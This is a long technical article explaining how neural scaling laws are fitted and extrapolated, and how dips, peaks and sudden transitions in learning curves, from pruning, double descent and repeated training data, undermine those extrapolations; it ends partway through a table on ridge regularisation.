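# Extrapolating scaling laws when test error has dips, peaks and sudden drops

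## Learning curves, scaling laws and what an extrapolation assumes

A scaling law is a formula for how a machine-learning model's error changes with the amount of training data, the size of the model or the amount of computation used to train it. Developers fit the formula to a series of small, cheap training runs and use it to predict the error of a larger run before they do it. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trace the method for neural networks back to work by Cortes and colleagues in 1994. Developers now use it to make expensive decisions, such as which design to train at full size and how to split a budget between a bigger model and more data.

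The quantity to predict is test error, the model's average error on examples that were not in its training data. For an image classifier, this is usually the percentage of images it labels wrongly. For a language model, it is usually a loss, a number that grows as the model gives lower probability to the actual next word. The same formulas apply to both.

A learning curve plots test error against the amount of training data or the size of the model. Many researchers also use the name for a plot of error against training time, which *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) calls a training curve to avoid confusion. A training curve shows one model going over the same examples repeatedly, while each point on a learning curve needs a new training run. The result of a single run depends partly on its sample of data and its random starting point (its seed), so a careful learning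 curve shows the average of several runs at each size.

### Data, parameters and compute

Data means the number of training examples or, for language models, the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a standard language model trained on its data once, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) writes as C ≈ 6ND. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

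Each choice of horizontal axis gives a different curve, so a slope measured on one axis does not directly apply to another. If the model stays the same size while the data grow, it eventually runs out of capacity. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found that a speech recognition model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A curve against compute usually shows the best result at each budget, over all ways of dividing that budget between parameters and data.

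### The power law and its floor

The simplest scaling law is a power law:

y = a x^(-b)

Here x is the scale, y is the test error, a sets the height of the curve and b > 0 sets how fast it falls. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) labelled this formula M1 in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. Its defining property is that multiplying the scale by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by a fixed factor. If a tenfold increase in data halves the error, the next tenfold increase halves it again.

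Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b log x, so a power law plotted on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −b. This is why scaling plots nearly always use logarithmic axes. Equal distances on these axes represent equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Extrapolating a power law means extending its straight line.

Small differences in b greatly change how much data is needed to reduce the error. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. Hestness and colleagues found values of b between about 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Halving the error takes about 7 times as much data when b is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much when b is 0.07.

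A pure power law heads towards zero error, which few real tasks allow. The second formula, M2, adds a constant:

y = a x^(-b) + c

The constant c is the floor, or irreducible error, which remains however large the scale. Some of it comes from the task, since the same input can have more than one correct output, and some from faults such as wrong labels. When only the data grow, the limited capacity of the fixed model also adds to it. On logarithmic axes, M2 bends and levels off as it nears c, and only the excess error, y − c, follows a straight line. Fitting a straight line to the raw errors therefore tends to give the wrong slope. Barkeshli and colleagues report that leaving out the floor can easily make the estimated exponent less than half its proper value.

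### Three regions of a typical curve

Hestness and colleagues (2017) sketched a learning curve with three regions, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) redraws their sketch. The left region is a plateau where the model has too little data to do better than guessing. The middle is the power-law region, where each additional example reduces error by a predictable amount. The curve flattens again on the right, at the error floor.

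The first plateau is easy to find in practice. Hestness and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Models trained on fewer than about 25 images per category did little better than chance, which is an error of 99.9% on that task. They confirmed the floor on toy problems, but none of their real applications had reached it.

M1 describes only the middle region of the sketch, and M2 only the middle and the right. A few runs on the left-hand plateau can spoil either fit, because those points carry almost no information about the later slope.

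### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has 40% error after training on 1,000 examples and 20% after training on 10,000. The tenfold increase halved the error, so a power law with no floor has exponent b = log10(2) ≈ 0.30 and predicts 10% error at 100,000 examples.

If the floor is instead 5%, the excess error fell from 35 points to 15, a factor of 3/7. Another tenfold increase should leave 15 × 3/7 ≈ 6.4 points of excess, for a total error of about 11.4%. The exponent also changes from 0.30 to 0.37.

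| Training examples | Error with no floor | Error with a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 3,162 | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 11.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 7.8% |

In the row for 3,162 examples, halfway between the two measurements on a logarithmic axis, the two curves differ by less than 0.4 percentage points. A third run there could in principle show which curve is right, but even with a test set of 10,000 images, chance alone moves a measured error of 28% by about 0.45 points either way. At a million examples, the curves are almost 3 points apart, and one predicts an error more than 50% higher than the other.

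Two measurements cannot determine the floor, since M2 has three unknowns. Any floor below 20% fits both points exactly. A floor of 15%, for instance, gives 16% error at 100,000 examples.

### Fitting the formula

With more than two or three runs, no curve passes through every point, so the usual method is least squares, which chooses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the measurements. For M1, taking logarithms turns this into fitting a straight line, and a standard formula gives the line's slope and height directly. Taking logarithms also makes the fit weigh relative gaps, so missing a test error of 40% by 4 points counts the same as missing one of 10% by 1 point.

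M2 has no such direct solution, because the floor that must be subtracted before taking logarithms is unknown. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues hold the floor at a trial value and solve for the other constants by least squares, then adjust the floor slightly in the direction that improves the fit, and repeat until the values stop changing.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the more elaborate recipe commonly used for large language models. The formula has one power-law term for parameters, one for data and a shared floor, which makes five constants. The fit uses a Huber loss instead of squared error. This loss grows with the square of a small gap but only in proportion to a large one, so a single bad run has less influence. Because a search for the best constants can get stuck in a poor solution, the original version starts the search from 4,500 different points and keeps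 the best result. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that over half of the papers it covered gave little or no detail of how they fitted their power laws.

### Fitting well and predicting well

A curve's good fit to the measurements is weak evidence that it will predict well beyond their range. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted M2 with several different exponents, adjusting the other two constants each time. The curves almost coincided over the measured range. An exponent of b = 0.24 fitted best there, but b = 0.40 gave the best predictions between one and two billion examples.

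The problem persists with modern fitting methods. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of language-model runs, applied the standard recipe, and searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When extended to 300 times the largest run, the curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Part of that spread came from poor searching, since the standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible. But on synthetic data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

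Much of the forecast error comes from misestimating the floor, c. As x grows, the term a x^(-b) shrinks toward zero and the forecast approaches c, which is the constant that runs with error far above the floor constrain least.

For these reasons the sensible test of a scaling law is to fit it to the smaller runs and score it on larger ones that the fit did not use. The usual score is the root mean squared logarithmic error, or RMSLE:

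RMSLE = √( average of (log y − log ŷ)² )

where y is the measured error, ŷ is the predicted error, the logarithm is the natural one and the average runs over the held-out points. A score of 0.05 means that predictions are typically off by about 5%. Like a fit on logarithms, the score depends on ratios: predicting 10% when the truth is 9.9% costs the same as predicting 100% when the truth is 99%. In the worked example, someone who assumed no floor when the true floor was 5% would score 0.13 at 100,000 examples and 0.44 at a million.

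### The assumption behind every extrapolation

Held-out runs can show that a formula worked up to the largest size anyone has trained. Extrapolating further assumes that the regime seen in the small runs continues, which no fit can check. Zhao and Ren say that an exponent describes the measured family of models over the fitted interval, and the arithmetic does not extend that interval. One useful check, from the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is to look at the pattern of the gaps between the curve and the measurements as well as their average size. Gaps that scatter at random look like noise, but if the curve is too high at one end and too low at the other, the regime may already be changing.

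The assumption also covers how the models were trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. They saw no scaling law when they tried four combinations, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so careless tuning changes the curve's shape as well as its height. Hestness and colleagues had earlier seen an extreme case, in which badly configured models did no better than guessing even with enough data to be in the power-law region.

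When the regime changes, the learning curve can take several shapes. The sketches below list the test error at successive sizes, each ten times the previous one.

At a peak, test error falls, rises to a local maximum and falls again. For example, four successively larger runs might have errors of 30%, 22%, 27% and 15%. Someone who stopped at the third run could easily conclude that scaling had started to make the model worse.

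A dip is a stretch where error falls below the level on either side, as in five runs with errors of 20%, 20%, 15%, 20% and 19%. Extrapolating from a dip can make the forecast too optimistic. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through the second and third runs forecasts an error of about 11% for the fourth, but the measured error is 20%.

A transition is a change from one regime to another, most often from a plateau to a power law. It may be gradual or sharp. If successive runs have test errors of 90%, 90%, 89%, 45% and 25%, the transition is sharp, and the first three runs show almost no sign of the drop to 45%.

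Lasting worsening means that error rises with more data and does not recover within the measured range, as in the sequence 20%, 15%, 17%, 21%. Without training on a larger dataset, we can't distinguish this from the rising side of a peak.

Loog and Duin introduced the term "dipping" for error that falls at first, then rises and never recovers, even with unlimited data, so in the research literature it does not mean a temporary dip. Viering and Loog explain that this can happen when the training procedure optimises a different quantity from the one plotted.

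M1 and M2 cannot reproduce any of these shapes. The slope of either formula never changes sign, as Caballero and colleagues point out, so neither can fall and rise in the same curve. Both also fall fastest at the start, so neither can produce a plateau followed by a drop. Formulas with breaks, where the curve changes from one slope to another, are meant to fit these shapes.

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for a range of mostly classical methods on 265 datasets and found that about 14% of the curves departed significantly from a steady fall in error with diminishing returns. The datasets are mainly small tables, so this figure does not carry over to large neural networks. Learning curves for large networks also usually have far fewer points, so an irregularity between two points can be missed. Neural networks do show irregular curves, and a study of image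 networks with many of their weights removed reported that dips made extrapolation unstable.

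## Pruned image networks: where dips were found to prevent extrapolation

In *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2021) looked for a scaling law for pruned networks. Pruning removes some of a network's weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters, so that the network takes less memory and computation to run. Developers can often remove between half and four fifths of the weights without raising the test error.

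The goal was to find which member of a family of networks to prune, and how far, to get the smallest network whose error stays below a chosen limit. Doing this by trial means pruning every member, and each one can take days or weeks. Fitting a scaling law to a few small networks would take much less time. Extrapolating from small networks worked fairly well on a small image dataset but failed on ImageNet, where the error curves had pronounced dips.

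The scale in this work is density, the fraction of weights that remain after pruning. An unpruned network has density 1, so pruning moves a network from right to left along its learning curve.

### How iterative magnitude pruning works

Rosenfeld and colleagues used a standard method called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train a new network for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and save a copy of its weights.
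2. Train it to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest absolute values, comparing weights across all layers at once.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their saved values from epoch 10, which is called rewinding, and train to the end again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the network reaches the desired density.

After k rounds the density is 0.8^k, which is about 0.11 after 10 rounds, 0.012 after 20 and 0.0012 after 30. Each round starts from the result of the one before, so reaching a low density requires running all the earlier rounds. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, full training took 160 epochs, and ten rounds of pruning added another 1,500.

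### A formula for one network

The plot of error against density on logarithmic axes had three regions. Removing the first weights left the error on a plateau near its unpruned level. Further pruning raised the error along a straight line, as in a power law. At very low densities, the curve flattened again on a high plateau.

Their formula joins these regions smoothly. The paper writes it with complex numbers, but it has an equivalent real form:

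E(d) = u × [ (d² + q²) / (d² + p²) ]^(γ/2), with q = p × (h/u)^(1/γ)

Here d is the density, E(d) is the predicted error, u is the measured error of the unpruned network, and h is the error on the high plateau. The exponent γ is the steepness of the power law between the plateaus. The curve leaves the low plateau at density q and bends into the high plateau at density p. The value of q follows from the other constants.

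The three regions appear when d is far from p and q. If d is much larger than q, the fraction in brackets is close to 1 and the error is u. If d is much smaller than p, the fraction approaches q²/p², which makes the error h. Between p and q, the error is approximately h × (p/d)^γ, a power law in density.

The parameters h, γ and p were fitted separately for each CIFAR-10 network by least squares on the relative deviations. Across all the networks, the predictions deviated from the measured error by less than 2% of its value on average, with a standard deviation below 4%.

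### One law for a whole family

Separate constants for every network are no help in predicting a network that nobody has pruned yet. To get a single set, the authors looked for combinations of depth, width and density that gave the same error. On logarithmic axes these combinations fell on straight lines, except among the densest networks. Networks with the same value of

m = depth^φ × width^ψ × density

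therefore have about the same error. If ψ were 1, for example, doubling a network's width and halving its density would leave the error unchanged.

Replacing d with m in the formula, and p with a constant p′ on the same scale, gives a joint law with only five constants: h, γ, p′, φ and ψ. In the power-law region it reduces to h × (p′/m)^γ, which doesn't include the unpruned error. This is why networks that start with very different errors can fall on the same line once enough of their weights are pruned.

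The amount of training data does not appear in the law either, and affects the prediction only through u. Since u is an input, a developer must still train each large network once without pruning, or predict its error with an ordinary scaling law. The developer can then skip all the pruning rounds.

The tests of the law used residual networks, a common design for image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 tests varied the depth from 8 to 98 layers, the width from 1/16 to 4 times the standard one, and the training data from the full set down to 1/64 of it. This gave 152 configurations and 4,301 measurements at different densities, each the average of three seeds. The ImageNet tests used a 50-layer network at up to five widths and three dataset sizes, giving 15 configurations and 274 measurements from a single seed. The tests left out configurations so large for their data that extra width or depth raised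 the unpruned error, so the sample excludes one kind of irregularity by design.

When the law was fitted to all the points, its mean deviation was below 2% and its standard deviation below 6% on both datasets. Repeating the CIFAR-10 runs with different seeds gave a standard deviation of 3.4%, compared with 5.8% for the law, and the authors suggest that much of the law's error may be measurement noise. This seems to overstate the role of noise. The variances of independent errors add, so noise of 3.4% would account for about a third of the law's squared deviation, and less when each point averages three runs, with the rest coming from the formula.

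The law can also be fitted to few measurements. With 40 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 networks, or 15 configurations at all their densities, the quality of the fit varied by only about one percentage point between random selections. But these selections came from the whole range of sizes, so they test interpolation rather than extrapolation.

### Extrapolating from small networks

To test extrapolation, the authors fitted the law to four small CIFAR-10 networks, with 14 or 20 layers and 1/8 or 1/4 of the standard width, and then predicted the error of all the larger ones. The mean deviation was below 7% and the standard deviation below 6%.

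The spread was therefore no wider than before, while the limit on the mean had risen from 2% to 7%. The predictions seem to have shifted together, which points to a systematic error. Noisier constants would have scattered the predictions more.

The dips were especially pronounced on ImageNet, most of all with the smaller datasets, and the authors say they were "preventing stable extrapolation". They give no plot or number for the attempt, so we can't tell how deep the dips were in the networks they tried to extrapolate from, or how badly the forecasts missed. With a single seed, we also can't easily tell how much of any one dip was due to chance. Caballero and colleagues later fitted their formula with breaks to one of these ImageNet curves.

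The same law had matched the ImageNet measurements about as well as the CIFAR-10 ones when it was fitted to all the sizes, so a user who judged it by that fit would have had no warning that it would extrapolate poorly.

### Why the law cannot follow a dip

Suppose a network has an unpruned error of 8% and a high plateau of 64%, with γ = 1 and p = 0.005. Then q = 0.005 × 64/8 = 0.04, and the formula gives these errors:

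| Density | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% |
| 0.1 | 8.6% |
| 0.04 | 11.2% |
| 0.02 | 17.4% |
| 0.005 | 45.6% |
| 0.001 | 62.8% |

The prediction never falls below 8%. Because h is larger than u, q is larger than p, so the top of the fraction always exceeds the bottom. The fraction also grows steadily as d shrinks. The formula therefore predicts that pruning raises the error, whatever values the constants take.

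Pruning often lowers a real network's error slightly before raising it. If this network's error fell to 7.6% at density 0.5 before rising back past 8%, the formula would still predict 8.0% at that density. Rosenfeld and colleagues estimate that such misses bias their predictions by about 1% on average.

A 1% bias is smaller than the variation between seeds, but it harms an extrapolation more. The 1% is an average over all densities, while the errors are concentrated in the dips. If a fifth of the points lay in dips and the others had no bias, the predictions inside the dips would be about 5% too high. More measurements do not help, because the errors all have the same sign.

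The dip also distorts the rest of the fit, because least squares adjusts all the constants to reduce the misfit there. Suppose this makes the width exponent ψ too large by 0.1. Between the two widths in the CIFAR-10 test, 1/8 and 1/4, it changes m by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%, which is easy to miss among noisy measurements. Between widths of 1/4 and 4, it changes m by a factor of 16^0.1, or about 32%. With γ = 1, the predicted error for the wide network would then be about a quarter too low.

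The authors also fault the formula for using the same shape for both bends. In the example, the prediction at d = q is about √2 times the low plateau, and at d = p it is about the high plateau divided by √2. If a network's error left the low plateau abruptly and approached the high one gradually, the formula would not fit it with any choice of constants. Giving each bend its own shape would require more terms and constants, and the authors preferred a law with few constants, each with a clear meaning. They list modelling or reducing the dips as future work.

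### Why light pruning lowers the error

The traditional explanation is that a smaller network has less capacity to memorise its training examples, so it does better on new ones. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that larger networks often have lower test error even when they can fit every training example. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, tested the explanation by separating the effect of removing weights from that of the extra training that comes with pruning.

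They used five combinations of network and dataset, with three seeds each. Their main pruning method differs from Rosenfeld's only in that, after each round, it resets the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, but lets the surviving weights keep their trained values. As a control, they trained unpruned networks for the same number of epochs with the same repeated learning-rate schedule.

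The table shows test errors for four of the combinations. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 categories. The pruned results are for the density that did best on separate validation images. Errors varied by up to 0.4 points between seeds.

| Network and dataset | Unpruned | Pruned, learning rate reset | Pruned, weights also reset | Unpruned, longer training |
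|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 29.9% | 30.6% | 29.0% |

Training longer without pruning reduced error at least as much as the main pruning method did. On ImageNet, both gave an error of 23.4%. For VGG-16, the two matched at every density above 1%, not just the best one. Most of the dip on these datasets therefore seems to come from unequal training. The unpruned network gets one round of training, while a network at density 0.11 has had ten more. Giving the unpruned network the same training would lower the starting point of the curve and flatten much of the dip, but it would take considerably more compute.

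This explanation applies less directly to Rosenfeld's experiments, which used the method in the "weights also reset" column. That method keeps nothing from a network's earlier training except the choice of which weights survive. With it, the improvement is within the noise for ResNet-20 and absent for ResNet-32. This fits the slight dips that Rosenfeld and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, but their deeper dips on ImageNet still have no tested explanation.

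Jin and colleagues also found that, at the best density, the pruned networks fitted their training data at least as well as the unpruned ones. The improvement on the fifth of examples with the most influence on the model was 3.5 to 71 times as large as on the rest. The researchers call this effect "better training" and saw it for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at densities from 0.80 down to 0.26.

At densities from about 0.09 to 0.01, the same network fitted its training data worse than the unpruned one, but its test error was still lower for part of the low-density range. The paper attributes this to regularisation, anything that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Image datasets contain some wrong labels, and a network that fails to learn them can do better on new images.

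To test this, they replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones. With 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, unpruned VGG-16 had a test error of 31.5%. Longer training reduced it only to 28.2%, but pruning reduced it to 15.5%. With 15% of the labels wrong, the unpruned network learned nearly all of the wrong labels, and its average loss on the mislabelled images was 0.06. The best pruned network had an average loss of 3.28 on those images and 0.31 on the correctly labelled ones.

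Narrower unpruned networks gave a similar benefit. Narrowing VGG-16 reduced its error to 17.4% with 30% wrong labels, but brought no improvement with the original labels. Smaller size therefore explains part of pruning's effect, mainly when many labels are wrong. On ImageNet with 15% wrong labels, however, the best pruned network fitted the mislabelled images slightly better than the unpruned one, and pruning reduced test error only from 26.4% to 26.1%.

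*Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) also offers some theory for the effect of removing weights alone. It analyses a two-layer network that loses random weights before training. Each input combines a signal that identifies its class with random noise. Mild pruning preserves the signal in the network's features and reduces the noise, so the paper's upper limit on the test loss falls as more weights are removed. With very heavy pruning, the network can still memorise its training data but does no better than guessing on new data. A falling upper limit does not prove that the loss itself falls, and this network is far simpler than an ImageNet classifier.

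These results suggest that the position and depth of a dip depend on the training schedule and label quality. Rosenfeld's law accounts for these two factors only through the unpruned error. Two networks with the same unpruned error could have quite different dips, and a dip in a small network may not appear at the corresponding density in a large one.

### Wrong labels can also produce a peak

He, Xie and colleagues (2022) reported in *Sparse Double Descent* that moderate pruning can make the error worse before heavier pruning improves it. They corrupted 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels, then trained a small network on MNIST with five seeds and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three seeds. Like Rosenfeld and colleagues, they removed 20% of the weights per round.

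As pruning proceeded, the test error typically went through four phases:

- Light: the error stays close to its unpruned level.
- Critical: the error rises to a peak, around the density where the network starts to lose its ability to fit every training example.
- Sweet: the error falls, often well below the unpruned level, generally after more than 90% of the weights have gone.
- Collapsed: too few weights remain, and the network fits neither the training data nor the test data.

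This resembles double descent in unpruned models, where a similar peak appears as the model grows. With more wrong labels, the critical phase moved to higher densities and the low-error sweet phase moved to lower ones. The pattern appeared with several retraining methods, and even with random pruning.

Light pruning lowers the error in one study and raises it in the other, possibly because better training helps only when the labels are right. Jin and colleagues found that, at densities above about 0.1, a pruned ResNet-20 fitted the wrong labels slightly better than the unpruned network did, which should make the test error worse. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

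He et al. offer a different explanation, based on how far training moves the weights from their starting values. On MNIST, this distance rose and fell with the test error and peaked at about the same density. On CIFAR, the distance had no such clear peak, so the evidence for it is mixed.

He et al. saw no clear double descent with the original labels. One reason they suggest is that the critical phase is narrow and many pruning studies measure too few densities to catch it. A study that measured only densities of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 could easily miss a peak between two of them. The peak also depends on when training stops. He et al. plotted the error at the last epoch, and when they used each network's best epoch instead, the peak nearly disappeared.

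### Later laws for pruned models

Recent work has moved from image classifiers to language models. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) pruned language models during their initial training. They took the standard five-constant formula for language models and replaced the parameter count with its average over the training run. When they fitted it to 30 models that started with 58 to 468 million parameters, its average error in predicting loss was 0.016. The error averaged 0.007 for unpruned models and 0.03 at a density of 0.4, a difference they attribute to regularisation that the formula leaves out. The formula cannot produce a dip because a lower average parameter count always gives a higher predicted loss.

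Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, modelled the change in loss after pruning separately for mathematics, code and question answering. For mathematics and code they used:

change in loss = A × ((1 − d)/0.3)^γ

A is the change at density 0.7, and it depends on the model's size, the amount of data it was trained on and its loss before pruning. The law was fitted to models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters at densities from 0.6 to 0.9. For models not used in the fit, the predictions were off by 0.07 nats per token for mathematics and 0.10 for code, where a nat is the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms.

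Question-answering loss did not follow the law. In all nine models used to develop the law, pruning raised this loss at some densities and lowered it at others. The formula cannot produce both effects in one model, because A has a single sign for any given model. Fitting a separate regression at each density, with the model's size, training data and unpruned loss as inputs, reduced the misses for mathematics and code but raised the average miss for question answering from 0.50 to 0.81 nats. Cheng and colleagues therefore predict the change in question-answering loss from the median curve of the models they have already measured. A median curve can reproduce a dip that most of those models share, but it cannot predict how the dip changes in a larger model.

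Another theoretical paper, *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (2025), starts from the three-region curve, describing pruning as a low-error plateau, a power law and a collapse, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues did. In *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, Sous and Winer (2026) derive a curve that changes direction, but for models in which many activations are zero and no weights have been removed. Their model predicts a peak where there are just enough parameters to fit the training data, with a different power-law exponent on each side.

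## Peaks in test error: their cause and how to remove them before fitting

A peak like the one He and colleagues found in pruned networks also appears in ordinary models, and researchers understand its cause well enough to remove the peak in many cases. They call the pattern double descent because the error falls once before the peak and again after it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern to work by Opper about three decades before it got that name.

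Test error can peak as either the model or the dataset grows. With a fixed dataset, the peak comes where the model first becomes large enough to fit the training data exactly. With a fixed model, it comes where the dataset is about to become too large for the model to fit exactly. In both cases, the small runs can all lie on one side of the peak and the run being predicted on the other.

### The cause, in linear regression

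Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of p input features, with weights fitted to n examples by least squares. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) analyses a simple case in which the features are independent and normally distributed, the true relationship is itself a weighted sum, and each label includes random noise.

Let the noise have variance 1, and let B be the sum of the squared true weights. B is also the error, apart from noise, of a model that always predicts zero. The noise variance is the floor, and the average excess error above it is:

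p/(n − p − 1) when n > p + 1

B(1 − n/p) + n/(p − n − 1) when n < p − 1

Nakkiran gives the versions for large p, which omit the −1. The average is infinite between the two ranges, where n differs from p by at most one.

The term B(1 − n/p) is the error from signal that the model misses. With fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent, which starts from zero and adjusts the weights in small steps, ends at the set with the smallest weights. Those weights capture nothing in the directions that no example covers, so they miss a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal. This term falls steadily as the amount of data grows.

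The other term, which comes from noise in the labels, causes the peak. When n is far below p, each new example points mostly in a new direction, and a small change to the weights fits its label. When n is close to p, a new example is almost a combination of the earlier ones. The model still has to fit its label exactly, including the noise, but can adjust the weights only along the small part of the example that is new. If that part has length 0.1 and the noise in the label is 1, the weights must move by 10 to fit the noise. Once n is well above p, the model can no longer fit the noise exactly, so the noise averages out.

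The table shows this calculation for p = 100 and B = 10. The last column gives the errors predicted by a power law through the errors at 10 and 50 examples.

| Examples | Missing signal | Noise term | Excess error | Power-law forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.11 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
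| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.8 |

The forecast is less than half the true error at 90 examples, about four times too high at 200 and 25 times too high at 1,000. More small runs would not have helped much, because the error falls until about 68 examples, so every measurement up to 60 looks like normal scaling. The error is 5.4 at 68 examples and does not fall below that again until about 120.

Points just past the peak bias the extrapolation in the other direction, making the predicted error too low. A power law through the errors at 200 and 1,000 examples has an exponent of 1.37 and predicts an error of 0.0047 at 10,000 examples, but the true value is 0.0101. At 200 examples the error is still falling from the peak, so the fitted curve is steeper than the true curve will be later.

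The same calculation applies when the model grows, because swapping n and p doesn't change the noise term. With 100 examples, the noise term is 10.0 for a model with 90 features, 11.1 with 110 and 0.11 with 1,000. The missing signal depends on how much information the added features carry, so the error after the peak can end up above or below its minimum before the peak.

Real features also vary in scale, which can produce more than one peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) simulated a problem with 30 features, half of which had ten times the variance of the others. The test error peaked at around 15 examples and again at 30.

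### Peaks in neural networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for these peaks in neural networks by varying the networks' width. They tested 18-layer residual networks and five-layer convolutional networks on image classification, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and transformers on translation. They trained many of the residual networks for 4,000 epochs, long enough for any network that could fit all its training data to do so.

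The peaks were strongest when the researchers replaced some of the training labels, usually 10% or 20%, with random ones. On CIFAR-10 with the original labels, the residual networks' test error only levelled off around the size where they began to fit every training example. With random labels, this plateau became a peak. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, a peak appeared even without added noise. The researchers think wrong labels matter because they make the data harder for the model to represent, and that other mismatches between model and task can have the same effect.

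Wrong labels, extra training examples and data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images) all moved the peak to larger models, since each makes the training set harder to fit. More data can therefore make some models worse. When the transformers translating German to English had 18,000 training sentences instead of 4,000, their loss was generally lower, but the peak moved to larger models and some mid-sized models did worse. Among the five-layer image networks, the benefit of more data and the shift in the peak cancelled out at some sizes, where four times as much data brought no improvement.

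To locate the peak, the researchers defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples the procedure can fit with almost no training error. They expect a peak where this number is close to the size of the training set. The number depends on training time as well as on the network, so a large network can pass through a peak during a single run. The researchers had no principled way to decide what counts as "almost no" error (they used 0.1), and their measure does not predict the peak's height or width.

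Recording each run's training error alongside its test error is an easy way to check for a possible peak before fitting. If the small models have high training error and the large model will have almost none, test error may peak at a size between them. When only the dataset grows, there may be a peak if the small runs fit their data perfectly and the large run cannot.

### Repeated data in language models

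Scaling studies of language models generally show no such peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that common training practices such as early stopping may be the reason. Another likely reason is that the models mostly train on each piece of text once, so they never come close to fitting their training data exactly.

Repeating some of the training data changes this. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) trained language models of different sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique, and the other 10% came from a small subset that the model saw many times.

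An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage, while far fewer or far more did little. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as a model half its size. The paper suggests that in the middle range the model may be able to memorise the subset, but only by using a large share of its capacity. Results were worst where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, as in double descent.

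In the models that saw the subset about 122 times, loss followed a straight line on logarithmic axes up to about 100 million parameters and then rose well above it. A power law fitted only to the models below that size would have matched them closely, but its forecast for larger models would have been much too optimistic. With ten times as many repeats, the harm appeared in smaller models. Those with 10 to 100 million parameters did only as well as models 0.55 times their size, though at a billion parameters the ratio had recovered to 0.8.

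Models trained only on unique text stayed on the straight line, so the most direct remedy is to remove duplicates before training. This isn't an option when the repetition is deliberate, for example because there is too little good text to fill the training run.

### Tuned regularisation

Ridge regression is the standard remedy in the linear case. It adds a penalty of a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. Fitting noise exactly near n = p requires very large weights, which the penalty discourages. Weight decay does the same in neural networks by shrinking every weight slightly at each update.

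Nakkiran and colleagues showed that the best λ in the linear setting above is p/B when the noise variance is 1, however many examples there are. In the worked example it is 10. For large n and p, the excess error e at this setting satisfies λe + ne/(1 + e) = p, which gives these values:

| Examples | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 90 | 11.0 | 3.2 |
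| 110 | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
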